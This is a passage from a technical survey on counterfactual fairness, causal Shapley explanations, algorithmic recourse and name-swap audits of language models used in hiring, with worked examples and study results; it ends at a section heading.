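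Suppose the university's prediction rises by c for each point above the group average. Under the second equation, a candidate 20 points above average would have been 20 points below it in the other group, so her prediction would change by 40c. If ε is 1, c can be at most 1/40, so her 20-point lead adds at most half a point to her prediction.

A NeurIPS referee objected in a published review that the method still requires a finite list of known models. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) proposes getting these models from experts and combining them into one graph. Each expert's graph counts as a vote for its arrows. Majority voting can create loops, so the algorithm considers arrows in order of their distance from the prediction and skips any that would complete a loop. It also removes the protected attributes and everything they affect,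 either before or after the vote. The result is fair according to the combined graph, but that graph will be wrong if most of the experts make the same mistake.

### Bounds on the COMPAS scores

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) start from the data and try to account for every causal model consistent with them.

1. A discovery algorithm called Fast Causal Inference finds the graphs compatible with the data, including graphs with hidden common causes.
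2. The analyst discards graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which prior offences affect age.
3. For each remaining graph, a sampler generates thousands of causal models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each.
4. The method pools the results and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

Step 3 is possible even though background variables could take any form. Rho and colleagues prove that, when the recorded variables have finitely many values, background variables with a limited number of states can reproduce both the data and the effect. For four yes-or-no variables connected by hidden causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states are enough. The sampler assigns each person a state that fits their record, updates the equations and the probabilities of the states, and repeats. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect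 and spurious effects.

For COMPAS, the outcome is a risk score above 5 out of 10, and the other variables are prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The table gives 95 percent intervals in percentage points. A positive number means that the group named first gets more high scores.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
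| Over 30 and under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The intervals exclude zero only for the spurious effect for race and the direct and indirect effects for age. The zeros in the table come from the learned graphs, which contain no arrow from race or sex to the score and no chain of arrows from race to the score.

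The result for race is less informative than its narrow interval suggests. Because the graph rules out direct and indirect effects, the spurious effect must equal the observed gap, so the interval shows only the statistical uncertainty about that gap. Under the same graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, despite the 25-point gap. Rho and colleagues still consider the spurious effect unfair, because an algorithm might infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-American defendants.

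The analysis with a fixed graph found a direct effect of race of about 6 points, an indirect effect of about 8, and a spurious effect of only 4. It assumed that race can affect prior offences and that no hidden factor affects both. In the learned graph, the association comes from hidden common causes instead. Rho and colleagues also compared different groups, left age and sex out of the model for race, and reduced every variable to two values. Although their method can combine many graphs, they used only one for each attribute, so the intervals do not account for uncertainty about the graph.

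The age results are also unsettled. The direct and indirect intervals in the table describe people over 30. For a change from under 30 to over 30, the paper reports a direct effect between −23.5 and 0.1 points and an indirect effect between about −10 and 10. Both intervals include zero. The average direct effect over everyone lies between −0.4 and 9.8 points, mostly in the opposite direction.

Finally, the middle 95 percent depends on which models the sampler generates most often. In the court example, even unlimited data could only narrow the answer to between a third and one, but a sampler that seldom produced models near the ends of that range would give a narrower interval. An interval can therefore exclude zero even though some model with no effect fits the data. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

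### Carrying doubt about the graph into the score

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measure how much an audit changes from one plausible graph to another. They resample the data, usually 100 times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and list every graph it leaves open. For each graph they fit linear equations, calculate everyone's counterfactual record and count how many predictions switch. They also measure disagreement about each arrow by its entropy,

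H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

where q is the share of graphs that contain the arrow. H is zero when the graphs all agree and highest when they split evenly.

They applied this to classifiers they had trained to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. When they placed race, age and sex before all other variables, the discovery step produced 352 graphs. Of the White defendants whom a random forest classified as unlikely to reoffend, 42.2 percent (interval 41.7 to 42.3) would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. For logistic regression, the figure was 26.5 percent (interval 24.5 to 29.1).

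According to the graph that Rho and colleagues learned, changing a defendant's race would not affect the COMPAS score. The two studies examine different predictors, but they also make different assumptions. Valério and colleagues assume there are no hidden confounders, so they must treat any association between race and prior offences as an effect of race. Their narrow intervals show that the 352 graphs give similar answers under that assumption.

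Their simulation shows how a restriction can produce false confidence. When they specified only that the protected attribute came before the other two variables, 57.9 percent of a logistic regression's negative predictions switched to positive, with an interval from 50 to 66.7 percent. When they instead forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of those variables, the figure was 0.4 percent, with an interval from 0 to 6.7 percent. The two intervals do not overlap, so at least one excludes the true value.

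### Testing the Berkeley data for discrimination

The statistician William Kruskal objected to comparing Berkeley's male and female applicants within departments, because a hidden factor, such as state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allow for such factors and test whether the data are compatible with no direct effect of sex. If there is none, every department d must satisfy

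P(chooses d and gets in | woman) + P(chooses d and is rejected | man) ≤ 1

and the same inequality with the sexes exchanged. Without a direct effect, nobody could be both a person who would choose d and get in as a woman and a person who would choose d and be rejected as a man. The two shares therefore cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

In the invented university, 80 percent of men and 30 percent of women applied to Chemistry. If Chemistry had rejected all of those men and admitted all of those women, those two shares would sum to 110 percent, which would prove a direct effect. With the actual admission rates, if everyone had to apply to Chemistry and there were no hidden factors, the direct effect of being a woman would be 5 percentage points in women's favour. With hidden factors, it could be anywhere from −48.5 to 41.5 points.

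Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and all of them satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data. The test was unlikely to give any other result, because none of the six departments attracted more than about a third of the applicants of either sex, so the sums would have stayed below 100 percent whatever the departments had decided.

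### When an interval includes zero

An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that a system is fair. The indirect effect of sex on COMPAS scores lies between −2.0 and 16.6 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a large one that raises men's scores. An interval from −1 to 1 would also include zero but would support the claim that any effect is small, provided the causal assumptions hold.

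A regulator should set the largest acceptable effect in advance and check whether the whole interval of estimated effects lies within that limit. When the interval excludes zero, the auditor can report how strong hidden confounding, measured by Γ, would have to be for the interval to include zero, and ask people who know the institution whether it could be that strong.

If an interval is wide because the sample is small, more records will help narrow it. If it is wide because many causal models fit the data equally well, the auditor needs another kind of evidence, such as a measurement of the suspected confounder or an experiment that changes only the sex stated in a file.

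## Explaining a prediction by changing its inputs

When a computer program makes the decision, it is easy to change only the sex stated in a file and see whether the decision changes. Editing other entries in the same way shows which inputs the model uses. An applicant refused a loan usually wants to know what she could change in her life to get it. If she earns more, she will probably save more too, so a real change in one input brings changes in others. The two questions can have different answers even for a very simple model.

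### Shapley values

A Shapley value is one feature's share of the difference between a model's output for a particular person and its average output. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a model, the calculation starts with none of the person's features known, adds them one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With n features,

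φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The shares always add up to the whole difference.

A model needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to fill in the features outside S somehow, and this choice can change the explanation completely. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂. Each is 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest, and the two are always equal. The model's output is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1 the output is 1 and the average is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to share out. Once x₁ is known, the output is certain. The only uncertain quantity is v({2}), the expected output when x₂ alone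 is known, and averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (1 − v({2})) and φ₂ = ½ · (v({2}) − 0.5)

- Conditional Shapley values fill in x₁ from people who also have x₂ = 1. All of them have x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature gets 0.25.
- Marginal Shapley values fill in x₁ from the whole population, as if an engineer had edited x₂ in the file and left x₁ to chance. Then v({2}) = 0.5, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.
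- Causal Shapley values fill in x₁ with the value it would take if someone set x₂ to 1 in the real world. If x₂ causes x₁, each feature gets 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does nothing to x₁, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

Suppose x₁ records whether an applicant has a job. If x₂ is a professional licence that leads to the job, getting the licence would change the output, even though the model never uses x₂. But if x₂ is a staff pass that comes with the job, printing a pass would not change the output.

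### The dispute over absent features

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used software package, in 2017. They defined its values by conditioning but approximated them with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages should have been the definition. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the model. Changing one of those numbers doesn't change the others, even if the real features affect one another, so the marginal average is the correct result of an intervention on the model's inputs. For this reason, many researchers call marginal values "interventional".

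They tested their view on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal Shapley values were closer to this than conditional values, both on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. But in a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals this quantity by definition, so the test could hardly have favoured conditional values.

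The argument against marginal averages is that they require running the model on people who do not exist. In the example, half of the filled-in records have x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, a combination that never occurs. With census data, the same procedure can produce a husband who has never married. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that a neural network's outputs for such records may be meaningless, because training did not constrain them.

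This also makes marginal values easy to manipulate. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output for every real person, but replacing f with g lowers the marginal value of x₁ from 0.5 to 0. If x₁ is sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, a company could remove the influence of sex from the explanation without changing any decision. Frye and colleagues nearly did this with a neural network that predicts income from census records. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. Conditional values were similar for both networks.

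Conditional values have the opposite weakness as a test for discrimination. They assign credit to sex whenever it is associated with something the model uses, even a qualification that everyone considers legitimate. When sex is the first feature added, its contribution is the average prediction for that person's sex minus the average for everyone, which would be zero under demographic parity. A large value may therefore show only that average predictions differ by sex.

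Frye and colleagues also tried to show that marginal explanations are often wrong. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree with one another, apart from random noise, and made 1 percent of the records outliers by reversing the first five features. A model detected the outliers perfectly. They reasoned that a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest values to the reversed features. Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The test assumes that an explanation should reveal what is unusual about the record, just as the test on linear models assumed that it should recover the coefficients, and neither experiment can settle which of these an explanation should do.

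### Adding causal knowledge

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditioning but average over only some of the orders. To emphasise root causes, they add causes before their effects. In another model of census incomes, they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other features, such as occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later features. Its asymmetric value accounted for roughly 3 percent of the model's accuracy.

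Asymmetric Shapley values can be used to look for discrimination by reversing the order of the inputs. In simulated admissions data, men and women had different admission rates (62 and 38 percent) only because they applied to different departments. When department came before gender, gender's asymmetric value was zero. In a second data set, men also benefited from referrals that were not recorded, and gender's value was not zero. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases. The test is similar to estimating a direct effect with department held fixed, and an unrecorded factor that affects both department and admission would bias both.

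In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the causal version and objected to both earlier approaches. Marginal values capture only direct effects, so a genetic marker that acts entirely through later symptoms would get no credit. Asymmetric values depend on conditioning, which cannot distinguish an effect from an association due to a common cause. For the model f = x₁, the table lists the shares of x₁ and x₂, in that order, under all four methods.

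| Method | x₂ causes x₁ | x₁ causes x₂ | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |

When x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to a feature the model does not use. Asymmetric values can also change when the analyst declares that x₁ comes before x₂, even if x₁ has no effect on x₂. Suppose a model's output is 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. For a person with an output of 1, each feature gets 0.25. Under the declared order, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 0.5. Causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each.

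Heskes and colleagues also split each causal value into a direct and an indirect part. When x₂ causes x₁, the 0.25 that goes to x₂ is all indirect. They illustrate the method with a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values divided the credit between season and temperature.

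There is no correct answer to check these explanations against. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal one because it fits psychological theories of how people assign causes, and they say that user studies should test whether it meets practitioners' needs. The marginal values would be more useful to an engineer who suspects a faulty thermometer, because they show how much the model depends on the thermometer's reading.

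Causal Shapley values do not require a full causal graph. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that computes them from a rough causal order supplied by the user, who groups together any features whose order is unknown. For each group, the user must also state whether the associations within it come from a common cause. In the bicycle study, the researchers assumed that the weather variables influence one another. A wrong assumption can move credit between features, as the table shows, and may not be detectable from the data alone.

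### The nearest change that would alter the decision

A refused applicant may have little use for a list of shares. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose describing a small change to her record that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank could tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved her loan at £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The bank can give these explanations without revealing how its model works, and Wachter and her colleagues argue that it should, even though European data protection law contains no binding right to an explanation.

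In their definition, every variable outside the explanation stays constant, and the ideal explanation changes the record as little as possible. "As little as possible" depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a bank lends when

income + savings ≥ 100

with both in thousands of pounds, and an applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 35. She is 5 short. If distance is the sum of the changes, adding 5 to income, adding 5 to savings and any mixture of the two are equally near. If it is ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest change adds 2.5 to each. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest giving people several explanations, chosen partly by what they are able to change.

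Their method does not need a causal model, because it describes only how the output depends on the inputs, not how the world works. This is enough to contest a decision. If the bank recorded her income as 60 when it was 65, the explanation shows that she was denied the loan because of the error.

### Causal recourse

Advice about how to get approved in future makes a claim about the world. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that a nearest-change explanation tells applicants which feature values would get them approved, but not how to reach those values. They instead use a structural causal model to predict the effects of an applicant's actions, and look for the set of actions that would lead to approval with the least effort.

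Suppose the applicant's savings depend on her income:

savings = 0.5 × income + 5

At an income of 60, this gives the 35 she has. Under the explanation that changes only income, she needs 5 more. But each extra thousand of income also adds 500 pounds to her savings, which raises the total by 1.5, so she needs only 5/1.5 = 3.33 more. Her income would then be 63.33 and her savings 36.67, which add up to 100.

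The simpler advice would work here, but it would have her do more than necessary. In other cases it can fail. If the only better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, so that each extra 1,000 pounds of income reduces her savings by 500, earning 5,000 more raises the total by only 2,500. The bank would refuse her again, because she would need to earn 10,000 more than she does now. Saving an extra 5,000 directly would be enough in either case, provided that this does not reduce her income.

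The bank will rarely know the equation exactly. If each extra thousand pounds of income might add anything from 300 to 700 pounds to her savings, she needs between 2,940 and 3,850 pounds of extra income, and only the higher figure is certain to be enough. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), a later paper co-written by Karimi, takes a probabilistic approach to this problem.

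Causal models are easier to test when they are used for recourse than for counterfactual fairness, because applicants do change their incomes and apply again, while nobody can change an applicant's race and observe the result. A bank could follow these applicants to find out whether its advice was correct. It would also have to keep its approval rule stable or honour the old one, since otherwise an applicant who meets the old requirements may be rejected under new ones.

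### Whether each group needs the same effort

A bank can approve men and women at equal rates and still make it harder for refused women than for refused men to qualify next time. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures this difference by calculating the smallest weighted change in features that would get each refused applicant a loan, then comparing the averages for the two groups. The paper does this once treating the features as independent and once using a causal model.

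Under a linear rule, if income and savings are equally hard to change, the applicant above needs an effort of 5/√(1² + 1²) = 3.54 when the features are independent. With the causal model, a unit of effort on income counts for 1.5, so she needs only 5/√(1.5² + 1²) = 2.77. The plan that takes the least effort is to earn 2.31 more and save an extra 1.54, and the higher income adds the remaining 1.15 to her savings.

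Fang and colleagues applied this to 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, using logistic regression and a causal graph learned partly from the data. Refused women needed more effort than refused men even when the model satisfied standard fairness criteria such as demographic parity. Adding a penalty for unequal effort during training reduced the gap by more than half and changed the model's predictions modestly. A penalty based on causal effort reduced the gap by more than 90 percent, but it worsened the predictions more and raised expected losses on the loans.

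The data contain only mortgages that lenders granted, so the "refused" women and men are borrowers the new model would have rejected. Fang and colleagues also warn that an effort gap is not in itself unfair, because one group's refused applicants may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment.

In logistic regression, the causal model divides every applicant's effort by the same number (1.27 in the example), so it does not change the ratio between the groups' efforts. If women need twice as much effort as men without the causal model, they also need twice as much with it. A penalty on the gap can also shrink the gap without changing that ratio. If the average efforts fall from 4 and 2 to 0.4 and 0.2, the gap shrinks by 90 percent, but women still need twice as much effort as men.

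The calculation also treats each change as equally difficult for everyone. If employers are less willing to give women a raise, a woman who needs an extra £3,000 faces a harder task than a man who needs the same amount. The measure would count their efforts as equal and so miss the kind of inequality it is supposed to reveal.

### Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual fairness

A counterfactual explanation does not show whether a model is counterfactually fair, because it changes some entries in a record and holds the others constant. Counterfactual fairness depends on whether the prediction stays the same when the protected attribute changes, along with everything it affects. The car insurance example shows how much the two can differ. Members of one racial group (A = 1) prefer red cars but are no more likely to have accidents. One insurer predicts accidents from the car alone,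 as 0.8X, and another uses X − A. The table shows how each prediction changes when A goes from 0 to 1.

| Prediction | Race changed in the file only | Race changed, with its effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8X | 0 | +0.8 |
| X − A | −1 | 0 |

The first insurer can truthfully tell a driver that she would pay less if her car were not red. This explanation does not mention race, and editing race in her file does not change her price, yet the predictor is counterfactually unfair. The second insurer's predictor is counterfactually fair, even though editing race changes the price, which looks like discrimination. The edit still shows that the second insurer uses race as an input, which may matter to a court considering disparate treatment.

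### Consistent explanations across groups

Some researchers want the explanations themselves to be fair. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) require that people who are alike in every relevant respect receive explanations with the same distribution, whatever their protected attribute. They argue that, without causal assumptions, observed data cannot show that this requirement is met.

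The test in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) is an approximation that avoids causal assumptions. It pairs each person with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar finances, then uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each feature contributed to the two predictions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from an average record to the person's own. The test then compares the two sets of contributions. A score of 0 means that the features contributed in the same proportions, and 1 means that they contributed in opposite directions.

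The table gives the percentage of people who received the same decision as their match but a substantially different explanation. The middle column covers three established methods for making decisions fairer.

| Data | No fairness constraint | Three fairness methods | Trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 68 | 90–92 | 17 |
| US census income | 68 | 91–93 | 1 |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 51 | 50–52 | 1 |

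On the German data, the figures for the fairness methods are higher because more pairs received the same decision and so could fall into this category. The explanations did not grow further apart on average, as the score hardly changed, from 0.56 without a constraint to 0.54 to 0.55 with one.

Different explanations also do not prove that a model treats the groups differently. Under the rule that income plus savings must reach 100, with contributions measured from an average record of 50 and 30, a woman with 60 and 35 gets contributions of 10 and 5, while a man with 55 and 40 gets 5 and 10. The bank applies the same rule to both and refuses both, yet their score is 0.32. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people add to the score and say that closer matches reduce this. The German data set has only 1,000 people, whom they matched on seven features, so close matches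 are probably scarce. Pairing men with other men would be a useful comparison, because if their explanations differ as much as those of men and women, sex is not the reason.

Popoola and Sheppard also report that training for consistent explanations, with no separate penalty on decisions, removed the gap in error rates between men and women on the German data. They suggest that fair decisions may follow from consistent explanations. But this version of the model may simply have learned to approve every applicant, which would also give men and women identical error rates. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8235. About 70 percent of the people in the data set are good credit risks, so approving everyone would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and the same F1 score (2 × 0.7/1.7 = 0.8235).

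## Editing text to measure bias and the influence of concepts

A loan record has a separate entry for sex, so an analyst can change it and leave everything else alone. A résumé has no such entry, but a first name, a pronoun or membership of a women's football club may reveal the applicant's sex. To test whether sex affects a language model's output, someone has to write a second version of the résumé that differs only in what it reveals about sex, run the model on both and compare the results.

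The same procedure works for any concept, meaning a human-understandable property of a text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, give the example of a restaurant review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. If a model predicts four stars for this review and five for a version with a friendly waiter, the effect of service on this prediction is one star. In general, for a model f, a text x and a concept C that changes from c to c′,

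individual concept effect = f(x<sub>c′</sub>) − f(x)

where x<sub>c′</sub> is the text that would have existed if C had been c′ and the background variables had stayed the same. The average concept effect is the same comparison over all texts:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The hard part is obtaining x<sub>c′</sub>, because nobody knows exactly what the diner would have written about a friendly waiter. Every method below uses some substitute for that text.

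### Swapping identity words

The simplest edit changes one word. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Words such as "gay" were relatively common in the training comments that people had labelled toxic.

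They call a classifier fair for a list of identity words if swapping one for another never changes the score by more than a set amount. They tried three remedies:

- Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder.
- Augmentation adds edited copies of the comments to the training data, with their original labels.
- Logit pairing adds a training penalty, λ times the difference between the classifier's raw scores for a comment and its edited copy.

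The table gives the average change in score when identity words are swapped in non-toxic comments.

| Method | Words used in training | Words left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Blindness and logit pairing almost eliminate the gap for the listed words but do little to reduce it for other words. Equal scores can also be wrong. For example, blindness gives both example sentences a 61 percent chance of being toxic, so the harmless sentence about straight people scores far worse than before. Logit pairing gives both 14 percent.

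Some pairs should get different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. The classifier trained with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had a counterfactual that should get a different score. Single-word swaps also produce odd sentences when a text refers to a group in several ways, as in a sentence about Christians going to church. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity words.

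### Names on job applications

Economists have long sent employers matched applications under different names to measure discrimination. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same test to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for 6,006 real US job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one profile at a time and had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

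Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, the White name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven of these results remained significant after a correction for testing many models. The largest of these gaps was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the race and gender gaps, in percentage points, for some of the models for which the paper reports both. Positive numbers mean that the model favoured White or male names.

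| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it. Their sample includes only one older model, so the evidence that newer models rarely favour White names is much stronger than the evidence about older models in general. Gao and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found within employers.

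The average gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that change with the name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. Its average gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since the model might also give different answers for two White names. Testing pairs of names from the same group would show how often that happens.

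Results from other countries are less consistent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, cites one study in which models shortlisted Indian applicants with dominant-caste names more often. It also cites a study that swapped names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

### What a swapped name can test

Changing the name on an application changes the race or sex that a reader perceives. It leaves the applicant's schools, grades and jobs unchanged, even though her actual race or sex may have affected all of them. The swap therefore measures only the direct effect of a perceived attribute on one decision.

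A screening model can pass this test and still be counterfactually unfair, like the insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars. But the test avoids most of the dispute over whether race can be a cause. Garg and colleagues make this point about their own method, which changes the words in a text rather than anyone's identity.

### Edits that change more than intended

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. A response to a Black-sounding name could therefore partly be a response to the social class the name suggests.

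Their own audit shows how much the choice of edit matters. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

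Keita and colleagues had given the male and female versions different stereotyped descriptions as well as different names, titles and pronouns. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", and an employer might reasonably pay those two people differently whatever their sex. To separate the two influences, they varied the descriptions independently of the names, titles and pronouns on 300 résumés with four models. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. A male name, title and pronoun raised it in only four, three of them with the ordinary recruiter. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

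Most of the models tested by Gao and colleagues favoured women, which seems to contradict this result. But the models made interview decisions in one audit and suggested salaries in the other, and a model could favour women for interviews but offer men higher salaries. Gao and colleagues also changed only names.

An edit can also fail to convey the attribute. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race or ethnicity in 504 of the résumés. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and the White versions 8 percent, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and White versions in this audit is therefore closer to comparing a stated race with an unstated one. Each group's résumés also listed different activities, some of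 which might be relevant to a job.

No single cue represents a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues that used more than 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the responses, and the choice of cue affected both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

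Auditors also need to know how much a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Keita and colleagues repeated some identical prompts to measure this, and recalculated the salary gap under 48 sets of analytical choices. When a model compares two applicants, their order also matters. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which ties and preferences for one position were as large as the demographic effects under study. An auditor can present each pair in both orders and average the results.

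### Bias that appears in realistic settings

A test with a well-controlled edit can still miss bias if the rest of the prompt is too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with prompts from earlier studies, which included an instruction not to discriminate. Four open models showed racial gaps of no more than about two percentage points in interview rates. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

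Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but deleting them made little difference.

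These results weaken any claim that a model is unbiased because it passed a standard name-swap test. An employer would have to test the prompt it uses, and test again after changing it. The experiment was simpler than real hiring, since most of its prompts had no detailed job description.

### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Since instructions in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so that texts signalling one race tend to lie further along that direction than texts signalling another. Their method works separately at each layer of the network:

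1. Run the model on texts that signal different races and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the average position of each group along u, and let b be the midpoint between them.
4. When the model screens a candidate, replace every activation v with

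v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the average position is 3 for texts with White names and 1 for texts with Black names, b is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, and their components perpendicular to u stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all cases. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts. Other researchers had earlier tried to remove race from two small models, but their method only roughly halved the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

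The edit had little effect otherwise. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the first group. This gap alone did not show that the models had responded to race, because colleges differ in more than the race of their students. But the edit also reduced the gap, even though its directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

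The method needs access to the activations, so an employer using a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it without the developer's help. The reported gaps are averages, so opposite effects on different candidates could cancel out.

### Estimating concept effects

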